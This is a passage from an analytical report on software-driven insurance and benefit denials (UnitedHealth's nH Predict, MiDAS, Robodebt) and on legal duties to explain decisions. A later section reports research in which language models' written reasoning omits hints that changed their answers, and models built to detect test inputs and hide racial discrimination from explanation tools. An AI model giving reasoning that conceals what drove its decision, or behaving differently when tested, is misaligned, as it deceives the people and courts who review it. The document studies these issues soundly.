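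The families say UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to fire staff who did not follow them. They point to the target, reported from internal documents, of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 17-day estimate, 1% is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to average stays and not to each patient. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the families' account of the tool's role and of the discipline.

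UnitedHealth says that only doctors can deny care at naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care. When a coordinator can't establish that a patient still qualifies, she passes the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and don't rely on nH Predict when they deny care.

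Even if that is accurate, the estimate could affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review patients. If the woman with the broken hip has an estimate of 17 days, her coordinator might schedule a review for day 15, while an estimate of 24 days might put the review a week later. The doctor who receives her file on day 15 may never see the estimate that helped set that date. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment.

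The company also says that coordinators haven't used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they did before then. Yet the judge wrote in his 2025 opinion that UnitedHealth denied "any use" of the tool. He may have condensed a narrower denial that anyone used it to make coverage decisions.

### The alleged 90% reversal rate

The families allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that UnitedHealth therefore knew the tool was inaccurate. News reports often call this a 90% error rate, but HEALTH CARE un-covered notes that, according to the complaint itself, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

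Among 100,000 denials, those figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of them were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. The reversal rate alone can't narrow that range.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong. The patient may have supplied new evidence, or her condition may have worsened. The families allege that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that reach the late stages of appeal to keep them out of court. If so, some reversals reflect legal strategy. The figures would still be a warning that an insurer should investigate.

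UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says that part of it seems to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. Newer official figures cover a different decision, whether to approve requests to enter a nursing facility. They come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). According to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, the report found that nineteen companies denied 12% of these requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of those they reconsidered.

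HEALTH CARE un-covered reports a 97% reversal rate for requests that naviHealth handled. That raises doubts about naviHealth's first decisions, but it doesn't show whether nH Predict caused them. The figures cover requests for admission to a facility, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for those requests a year earlier. Lokken, by contrast, lost coverage after he had been admitted.

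### Which claims survived

In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which of the families' seven claims could continue. He assumed their allegations were true and made no finding about how UnitedHealth used the tool.

UnitedHealth first argued that the patients couldn't sue because none of them had completed Medicare's appeals process. Tunheim excused them from that requirement. The patients said finishing the process was practically impossible because the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process. They also said some patients had gone without care and suffered harm that later payment couldn't repair.

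He then considered preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Medicare Act displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so he dismissed five of the seven claims.

| Claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | May proceed | The court need only compare what UnitedHealth did with its own documents |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith in the contract | May proceed | Same |
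| Insurance bad faith | Dismissed | The court would have to decide whether using nH Predict was reasonable, and Medicare has its own rules on how plans decide coverage |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The court would have to decide which care Medicare covers |
| Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes | Dismissed | These statutes regulate how insurers decide claims, as Medicare's rules do |

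The surviving claims depend largely on one sentence in the plan documents, which told patients that UnitedHealth's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make coverage decisions. If software made those decisions, the company broke its promise, even if the software was accurate. The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx involves a similar promise about medical directors.

The dismissed bad-faith claim would have required the court to examine the model much more closely, because a jury can hardly decide whether relying on nH Predict was reasonable without hearing how often it was wrong. *Lokken* therefore supports the hypothesis partly because federal law removed the claim that would have tested it.

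DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, warned that the ruling could lead to other lawsuits over whether an insurer's use of AI matches its contracts. An insurer might avoid such lawsuits by rewriting its contracts. If next year's plan documents said that software helps decide coverage, new patients would have a weaker contract claim, even if the software had not changed. They would have to rely on Medicare's own rules.

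### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and the families then asked for seven categories of documents and information. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which Elkins issued on March 9, granted at least part of what the families sought in all seven, although Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that she did so in six.

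| Category | What UnitedHealth had to provide | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for care after the hospital | Policies and training for nursing facilities since 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Documents on two other kinds of facility, where the company swore it doesn't use the tool |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, what it was meant to achieve, whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, and who built it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
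| Purchase of naviHealth, and finances | Documents on why UnitedHealth bought the company to handle these claims, and on expected savings | The value, revenue and profits of UnitedHealth's businesses |
| Investigations | Government investigations into nH Predict, or into AI in these claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Performance, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors | The same records for all other naviHealth staff |
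| The company's AI Review Board | Its documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing |
| Who ended coverage | Staff involved in 300 patients' cases, and those who trained staff to use the tool | Staff involved in every case |

Elkins denied access to the source code and data because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. Her refusal is the clearest support for the hypothesis in any of the insurance cases. A court can examine training manuals, pay and discipline records, and testimony to learn whether software took over decisions that the company had promised doctors would make. Someone who understands how offices work can follow that evidence without understanding statistics.

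The refusal also puts the families at a disadvantage. Their expert can't rerun nH Predict with a patient's fall added unless UnitedHealth provides a working copy, and the order doesn't require it to. The families may be able to prove that coordinators followed the estimate but still not know whether it was accurate.

Elkins also ordered documents from before July 2019, when naviHealth started working for UnitedHealth, so that the families could compare practices before and after. She cited a 2024 Senate investigation that she said "confirmed" that the denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company adopted naviHealth and nH Predict. Such a comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether the contractor, the staff or the software was responsible for the increase, because the company changed all three together.

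UnitedHealth said it couldn't meet the March 30 deadline because it had to collect records going back nearly nine years. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that Judge Elkins granted the extra month without comment.

### A late defense about premiums

The families want damages based on both the price of their insurance and the care they lost. They say they paid for a plan in which doctors decided claims but got a cheaper product. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked the court to let it raise the filed-rate doctrine as a defense (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). The doctrine bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect replace a regulator-approved price.

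Suppose a plan cost $50 a month, and a jury found it was worth only $40 without the promised review. An award of $10 a month would treat $40 as the proper price, although the federal Medicare agency had approved $50. The families could reply that they accept the price and want compensation for a service they never received.

The deadline for changing the pleadings had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth said it had not understood the families' theory of damages until April 2026. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families replied that their first complaint had described the overpayment. They added that the company had announced the defense on May 14 but waited until August 10 to file, and that they would need new evidence of what UnitedHealth had told the Medicare agency about nH Predict. In an earlier Minnesota case, *Taqueria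 El Primo v. Illinois Farmers*, the court declined to apply the doctrine because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to its regulator.

Elkins allowed the defense after a 41-minute hearing on September 1. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), she issued no written opinion and gave the families until October 14 to name their experts. UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days later. In her earlier *Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, but in September she told both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines.

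If the defense succeeds, it could eliminate much of the money at stake without anyone deciding whether nH Predict was accurate. The court would need to understand how Medicare approves premiums, which has little to do with AI.

### Humana, State Farm and Colossus

*Barrows v. Humana*, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, concerns the same tool. JoAnne Barrows, 86, broke her leg, and her doctor ordered her to put no weight on it for six weeks. Her complaint says Humana told her after two weeks that it would stop paying for her care. It alleges that Humana relied on nH Predict's estimates over doctors' advice and expected its staff to do the same. Humana has said that people remain involved in its decisions and that only its doctors issue denials. The suit was still pending in September 2026, with no finding about what the software or the doctors did.

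In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in December 2022, two Black homeowners allege that State Farm used fraud-screening software that singled out Black customers' claims for extra scrutiny. They could not see the software, so they relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers. Black respondents were 39% more likely than white respondents to say they had to submit extra paperwork. State Farm denies discriminating.

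In September 2023, Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed some of the claims but let the homeowners pursue one under the Fair Housing Act for disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one racial group more than others, whatever its purpose. At that stage, they needed only a plausible account of how the software could produce the difference, but to win they would have to show that it did. The survey alone can't show this, because adjusters might have asked for the extra paperwork on their own, or the two groups might have filed different kinds of claims. Experts could compare the fraud scores with what adjusters did next, or run the software on matched claims. The court would have to evaluate that work, so the hypothesis fits discrimination cases badly.

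The litigation over Colossus is much older. Insurers began using this program in the 1990s to value injuries from car accidents. An adjuster enters the injuries and treatments, and written rules turn them into a severity score. Each insurer "tunes" the program by using a sample of past settlements to set the dollar value of a score. If the sample implies $20 a point, the program suggests $10,000 for an injury that scores 500 points. If the insurer leaves its most expensive settlements out of the sample and the rate falls to $16, the program suggests $8,000 for the same injury.

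Claimants alleged that insurers tuned the program in this way to underpay them and discouraged adjusters from offering more. *Hensley v. Computer Sciences*, a class action filed in Arkansas in 2005, named the program's vendor and hundreds of insurers, many of which settled. In 2010, Allstate paid $10 million to settle a multistate investigation by insurance regulators. It also agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, to use a uniform method to choose the claims for tuning the program, and to supervise the program more closely.

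Neither settlement established that Colossus undervalued injuries. But the regulators examined how Allstate set up the program, so they got closer to a model's internals than the judges in *Lokken* have. They didn't need to follow its thousands of rules, because the important choice was which past settlements to include.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Two public programs provide better evidence than the insurance cases, because official reviews established what went wrong. The first is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013 while cutting its staff.

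MiDAS compared what benefit claimants had reported with employers' records. When the two didn't match, it could send the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information. Many people had stopped using the online accounts where these questionnaires appeared. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. She then had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount, plus interest. The state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

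Some of the mismatches arose because MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of the quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those when she had no work.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, when it stopped the fully automated decisions. An early review of 22,427 automated cases found that 93% did not involve fraud, a figure that news reports still quote. The complete results, which the agency announced in August 2017, were somewhat lower:

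| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages come to about 44,000 wrongful accusations. The agency refunded roughly $21 million.

The second row matters more for deciding whether to keep a human in the process. Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of cases without it, but the agency didn't assign them at random, so staff may have received easier cases or ones with more evidence. Even if staff caused the whole improvement, they still wrongly accused 44% of the people whose cases they handled, or about 9,900. Software that supplies bad evidence can evidently mislead staff even when it doesn't replace them.

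The courts dealt mainly with procedure. In early 2017, the agency agreed to review its automated cases to settle a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Zimmer*. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's highest court held that people could sue the state for money if it took their property without due process. The plaintiffs said the agency had seized their wages and tax refunds without proper notice or a chance to respond. The justices could assess that claim without knowing how MiDAS compared records. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

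### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

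Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. The scheme averages her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, counts A$500 as income in each, and demands some of her benefits back.

Before the scheme, officials had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by asking employers for records. At its peak, the automated system sent roughly that many letters a week. It put the burden on recipients, who had to produce payslips that could be several years old. If they didn't, the government relied on the average. Staff applied averages by hand in the scheme's first year, which was also unlawful.

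The government could demand repayment only if a debt existed, and a person's average income did not prove that they had earned too much in a particular fortnight. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, reached this conclusion in several cases from 2017. The government didn't appeal, and his decisions weren't published or binding in other cases, so it kept sending letters. Patients in *Lokken* allege something similar, that UnitedHealth pays claims at a late stage of appeal to keep the cases out of court.

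The question reached the Federal Court in *Amato v Commonwealth*. In November 2019, the government conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was invalid, and the court made orders to that effect without a trial. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and set out the scale of the scheme:

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
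| Money collected | About A$751 million | About 381,000 |
| Compensation in the settlement, including legal costs | A$112 million | Members of the class who qualified |

The government also agreed to return the money and cancel the debts. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation after the victims challenged the first settlement.

These figures are not an error rate, because some of the 433,000 people may have owed something. But the government had no lawful basis for the amounts it calculated from averages, so a program could have a respectable success rate and still be unlawful in every case.

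A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, examined why nobody had stopped the scheme. In her 2023 report, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel." She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and that officials had not told the ministers deciding on the scheme about this problem. The software was easy to understand, but establishing who had known about the legal advice took much longer and required Holmes to question ministers and officials under oath.

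### What the courts and inquiries had to understand

The table compares the cases. Where a case hasn't been decided, it gives what the court would have to understand to decide it.

| Case | Main issue | What the court or inquiry had to understand | Were the internals needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lokken* | A promise that clinicians decide | Plan documents, and how staff used the estimate | Not so far |
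| *Barrows* | Whether Humana could put an estimate ahead of doctors' advice | Probably much the same as in *Lokken* | Too early to say |
| *Huskey* | Racial disparities | Whether the fraud software caused them | Probably, or at least tests of its output |
| Colossus (Allstate) | Fair valuation of injuries | Which past settlements the insurer used for tuning | In part |
| MiDAS | Notice and a chance to respond | What people received before the state took their money | No |
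| Robodebt | Legal basis for the debts | One averaging formula | Only the formula |

The hypothesis fits *Lokken*, MiDAS and Robodebt well. It also fits the PxDx ruling, which depended on a promise and a statute, and the Houston teachers' case, where the secrecy of the scores was enough. In *Loomis*, the court let judges use risk scores without seeing the formula.

The Idaho Medicaid case is an exception, because the judge had to decide whether the data behind a formula could support reliable budgets. The second Post Office case is a clearer exception, because Mr Justice Fraser spent much of a long judgment on bugs in Horizon. In both cases, the claimants complained that the system produced wrong numbers, so the court had to examine whether it did. *Huskey* would probably become a third exception if it went to trial.

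These cases show that claimants can sometimes win without examining a model's internals, but the internals may still have affected whether the claims were decided correctly. The lawyers had good reason to choose arguments they could prove without the model, and several cases settled before anyone had to evaluate the software.

Even *Lokken*, which looks simple, may require the court to decide how accurate nH Predict was. The proposed class consists of people who lost benefits "due to" UnitedHealth's use of the tool. If doctors signed the denials, the families will have to show that its estimates changed what happened to patients. Staff testimony and discipline records may be enough to show this. If they aren't, experts could compare the dates coverage ended with the dates the tool predicted. A close match would suggest that staff followed the estimates, but UnitedHealth could reply that the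 estimates were simply accurate.

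## What an explanation must contain to be tested

The families suing UnitedHealth can point to a written promise that clinicians decide coverage. A claimant without such a promise has to challenge the reason her insurer gave for the denial, and whether she can depends on the kind of reason.

A legal reason explains how the policy applies to the facts, for example that a specific term excludes the loss. A causal explanation describes how a model reached its output, for example that two earlier claims raised a fraud score. A court reviewing a denial usually needs the legal reason, because the policy determines what the insurer owes, and policies don't normally make payment depend on a score.

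### One denial, four explanations

Suppose a homeowner claims $18,000 after water from an upstairs pipe ruins her kitchen. Her policy covers sudden leaks but excludes seepage that lasts more than 14 days. The insurer's fraud model gives her claim 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The insurer refuses claims that score above 0.70, so it refuses hers. It could explain the denial in at least four ways:

1. **Reason code.** "Code 47: claim failed verification."
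2. **Weighted factors.** "Your score was 0.81. We start every claim at 0.25. Your policy was 41 days old (+0.22), you made two claims in the past five years (+0.15), you sent photographs nine days after the loss (+0.12), and your contractor's estimate was not itemized (+0.07)."
3. **Changed result.** "If your policy had been more than a year old, your score would have been 0.66 and we would have paid."
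4. **Policy reason.** "Your policy excludes seepage lasting more than 14 days. Our plumber found rot and mineral deposits around the joint, which show that it had leaked for months."

| Explanation | What the claimant could check | What a judge could check | What a juror could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason code | Almost nothing | Whether the letter meets the insurer's duty to give reasons | Whether the insurer told her anything useful |
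| Weighted factors | Whether the facts about her are right | Whether the method that produced the weights is reliable, with an expert's help | Whether the factors have anything to do with a leaking pipe |
| Changed result | The age of her policy, but not the 0.66 | The 0.66, if an expert can rerun the model | Whether the age of a policy is a sensible ground for refusing to pay |
| Policy reason | The exclusion and the plumber's report, perhaps with her own plumber's help | What the exclusion means, and whether there is evidence that it applies | Which plumber to believe |

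The second and third explanations are more informative than the first, but neither gives a ground under the policy for refusing payment. The homeowner could verify every fact in the list of factors and still not know what she had to disprove.

Many policies let an insurer refuse a claim if the customer deliberately misrepresented something important, so the insurer might argue that the score shows the homeowner lied. But a score of 0.81 needn't mean an 81% chance of fraud. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 water claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 120 of those along with 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. Only 120 of the 610 flagged claims, about 20%, are fraudulent. A flag is therefore a good reason to send a plumber but poor evidence that she lied.

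### When a court also needs the cause

A reason based on the insurance policy can be correct and still conceal an unlawful practice. Suppose two neighborhoods, one mostly Black and one mostly white, each have 100 claims for slow leaks, which the policy excludes. The insurer sends a plumber only when the fraud score is high, which happens for 60 claims in the mostly Black neighborhood and 20 in the mostly white one. If the plumbers always recognize a slow leak, the insurer refuses 60 claims in the mostly Black neighborhood and 20 in the mostly white one.

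Each of the 80 denials has a sound legal reason. A court hearing a discrimination claim would still need to know what raised the scores, because the insurer overlooked the same exclusion far more often for white customers. The homeowners in *Huskey* make a related complaint about extra scrutiny.

A concealed payment target creates a similar problem. The insurer might normally refuse claims scoring above 0.85, then lower the threshold to 0.70 in December to meet an annual savings goal. The homeowner's claim, which scored 0.81, would have passed in November. A list of factors would not reveal this, because it explains her score but not the threshold. Her lawyer would need the threshold's change history and the emails about it. In a bad-faith suit, those records could show the jury that the insurer refused her claim to save money and looked for an exclusion afterward.

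### Explanations produced after the event

Complex models don't come with a list of weighted factors, so developers usually produce one afterward with a separate method, called post-hoc explanation. The method typically runs the model on many altered versions of a case to estimate how much each fact contributed to the output.

The estimates may not show how much a score would change if one fact were different. In the homeowner's list, late photographs added 0.12, but the method may have averaged their effect over many combinations of facts, and they may matter less when the policy is new. She might conclude that sending the photographs promptly would have lowered her score to 0.69 and got her claim paid, while an expert who reran the model with prompt photographs might get 0.76, still above the threshold.

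A company can also exploit these methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) examines two popular ones, which test a model on altered cases, many of them unlike any real case. The researchers built models that discriminated by race on real people but switched to a harmless factor when they detected an artificial case. The explanations often listed the harmless factor as the most important. Nobody has shown that an insurer does this, but because it is possible, a reassuring list of factors is weak evidence in a discrimination suit unless an expert can also test the model on real claims.

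Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that important decisions should not depend on simplified explanations of black box models. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether her case is one of them.

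Rudin would use models that people can follow from the start. She says these models often lose no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts such as ages and dates, although developers often assume otherwise. One of her examples uses three short rules based on age, sex and number of past offenses to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate on Florida data as COMPAS, the secret program in *Loomis*.

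A fraud model of this kind might give three points for a policy less than 90 days old, two for each claim in the past five years and one for late photographs, and flag any total of seven or more. The homeowner would have eight points. If one of the earlier claims belonged to the previous owner of the house, she could subtract two points and show, without an expert, that the correct total of six would not have been flagged.

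Insurers would object that fraudsters could use the same table to stay under seven. That is a fair reason not to publish the table, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a judge. Rudin's argument is also weaker for photographs and long medical notes, where simple models have more trouble competing with complex ones.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes a model that is too complex to understand from one that people can understand but whose rules don't make obvious sense. Simplifying the model solves only the first problem. Even with a points table, the homeowner can see that she loses three points for having a new policy but not why she should.

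A juror may fill that gap with intuition, reasoning that people who plan a fraud buy insurance shortly beforehand. This may be true. Or the developers may have trained the model on claims that adjusters only suspected were fraudulent, and the adjusters may have suspected new customers more often. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document their choices, so that others can judge whether a rule is justified. The most useful record for the homeowner would be the definition of "fraud" used in the training data.

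### Reasons written by a language model

An insurer may use one program to refuse a claim because of its score, then give a language model only the file and an instruction to write a denial. In that case, the policy reason the model writes is especially likely to omit what led to the refusal.

The problem remains when the model that makes the decision writes out its reasoning beforehand. Researchers test such reasoning by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

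*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) says that reasoning models acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time in a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers. The researchers' own averages were higher, at 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, although the rates for many kinds of hint were below 20%. Both models are now old, so these figures are not good estimates for the software an insurer might use today, but they show that detailed reasoning can leave out a fact that changed the answer.

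Newer findings are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison used only hints about what the user believed. It also cites work showing that a model can seem faithful while omitting key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. An insurer therefore can't rely on a result for one company's model when it buys another's.

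Whether written reasoning is faithful may also depend on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites a 2026 study of "performative" reasoning, in which a model goes on writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model given a fraud score of 0.81 and a threshold of 0.70 needs no further reasoning to refuse the claim, so three paragraphs about the pipe in the denial letter may have had nothing to do with the result.

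*Position* (2026) discusses a test in which a researcher changes the factors that the model's reasoning presents as decisive and sees whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. If the homeowner's letter relies on months of seepage, an expert could replace the plumber's report with one describing a sudden burst. If the model still refused the claim, the seepage did not drive the denial. This is counterfactual testing of the stated reason, and it requires the same preserved model and inputs.

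*Position* also proposes training models to pass such tests. That could make their reasoning more reliable, but a test of the factors a model mentions will not necessarily reveal a factor it leaves out. A lawyer who suspects that the homeowner's postal code mattered would have to change that in the test as well.

### The European right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to a causal explanation of some automated decisions. This right comes mainly from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved." The leading case interpreting it is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

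An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the firm told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation contradicted the decision.

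The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that the firm had to explain any difference between the score it disclosed and the one that led to the refusal. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as the third explanation does for the homeowner, but the Austrian court would have to decide that.

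An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted the firm to disclose much more so that the customer could check its account. The expert's list included the formula, the value the firm gave each fact about her, and scores it had calculated for the six months before and after hers. The EU court did not adopt this list and required only a concise and intelligible explanation. An explanation short enough for a customer to understand may leave out details she needs to verify it.

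The ruling is stronger on secrecy. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A regulator or judge can therefore compare the explanation with the real system even if the customer can't.

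If the homeowner lived in Vienna, she could use this ruling against an insurer that refused her claim based only on a fraud score. But the right applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, broadly those made without meaningful human involvement, so her insurer could reply that an adjuster made the decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could fill that gap, because it covers decisions an organization takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, even if a person makes them. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone seriously affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which would include why the claim failed. However, the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and only to the "high-risk" uses listed in the Act's Annex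 III, with some exceptions.

Most private claims handling is not on the list. The insurance entry, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It doesn't include home insurance, so the homeowner would have no right under Article 86. Health claims don't qualify either, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples. The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid, or how much to pay, is different from assessing a risk or setting a price, though it acknowledges that the result may affect what people get from their insurance.

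The law firm William Fry reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way. A court could still disagree, but the wording of the Act supports the Commission.

Public benefits get more protection because the list includes systems that authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, including health care. The Commission would include software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even when an official then investigates. A private insurer running a public health program might therefore owe people in the program an explanation that it would not owe its own customers.

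One of the Commission's exceptions is hard to defend. It would exempt software that summarizes medical reports for an official deciding on health benefits, provided the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If the summary omitted a patient's fall and the official never checked the reports, a system that the exception treats as low-risk would have harmed the patient.

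The consumer organization BEUC argues for broader duties in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says companies should explain these decisions without being asked, give reasons for any refusal, and provide enough information to support a complaint. It would also use *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to interpret Article 86. That is sensible, but better explanations would not help people whose claims fall outside the list.

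It is also unclear when the right takes effect. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the date as August 2, 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed the main rules for systems on the list to December 2, 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The postponement doesn't cover Article 86 itself, but it does cover the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so the right may be difficult to enforce before then.

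### US duties to give reasons

American law mostly requires legal reasons. ERISA requires a benefit plan to give the specific reason for a denial, and Labor Department regulations require it to cite the plan terms behind the denial. A health plan that denies care as medically unnecessary must also explain how its clinical judgment applies to the patient's circumstances, or offer to do so free of charge.

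The same regulations give claimants an underused way to learn about software. On request, a plan must provide free copies of everything relevant to the claim, including anything generated while deciding it, whether or not anyone relied on it. If the woman with the broken hip had belonged to an employer plan, the seventeen-day estimate would seem to qualify. She could request it during her internal appeal and respond to it before the record closed.

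A claimant would have to know to ask for the estimate, since the denial letter need not mention it. The regulations also don't clearly entitle her to the model or a way to rerun it. And many courts excuse imperfect letters if the plan substantially complied, so a plan can often omit small things without consequence.

State claims-practice laws govern the homeowner's insurer. Under the NAIC's model law, which many states have adopted in some form, failing to give a "reasonable and accurate explanation" of the basis for a denial is an unfair practice. California's statute requires the insurer to explain what it relied on in the policy, in relation to the facts or the law. The state's regulations require the insurer to give every factual and legal basis it knows of.

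An insurer could try to comply by citing the seepage exclusion and leaving out the fraud score. If it had refused the claim because of the score and found the exclusion later, the words "accurate" and "relied on" would give a regulator grounds to object. However, California lets insurers withhold information that would alert someone to a fraud investigation. This protects real investigations but also makes it easier to conceal a score that nobody investigated.

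Enforcement is also weak. In California and many other states, a customer can't sue under the claims-practice statute itself and must rely on the insurance commissioner to enforce it. Some courts, though, let juries consider a violation as evidence of bad faith.

### Whether the reviewer supplies the missing reason

A fraud score provides no reason for refusing a claim, but an adjuster can provide one if she investigates whether the policy covers the loss and remains free to pay. In the homeowner's case, she might send a plumber, read his report and conclude that the pipe had leaked for months. She would then be refusing the claim because of the long-term leak, even though the score prompted her to investigate.

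If the score had already determined the result and the adjuster then searched the policy for an exclusion to cite, she would only be justifying a denial the software had produced. The exclusion might still defeat a contract claim, but it would not show why the insurer refused to pay. A jury may need to know that reason in a bad-faith case.

Dates can help distinguish the two. The homeowner's lawyer can ask when the plumber visited, when the adjuster opened his report, and whether a draft of the letter already existed. If a language model wrote the draft, an expert can give the model the same file and tell it to approve the claim. An equally convincing approval letter would suggest that the reasons followed from the instruction.

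The case is harder when an adjuster reads the draft, checks it against the plumber's report and honestly agrees. Software wrote her reason, and the draft may have influenced her more than she realizes. But she can defend the reason with evidence that the homeowner can test, which is enough for most disputes about coverage. She still can't explain why the model scored the claim 0.81 or why the threshold fell in December. A homeowner who suspects discrimination or a hidden savings target therefore needs the model's records and settings, however carefully the adjuster read the file.

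## What the law requires of human reviewers

Medicare already restricts how an insurer may use an estimate like the seventeen days predicted for the woman with the broken hip. In 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued a rule requiring Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity by the individual patient's circumstances. A doctor or other health professional with suitable expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Under guidance from February 2024, a plan may use AI to predict how long a patient will stay, but it can't end her coverage on that prediction alone, according to Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024).

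State legislatures have written similar rules for the insurers they regulate. KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* shows that the number is growing quickly. The laws differ in what the person who signs a denial must do.

### The rules compared

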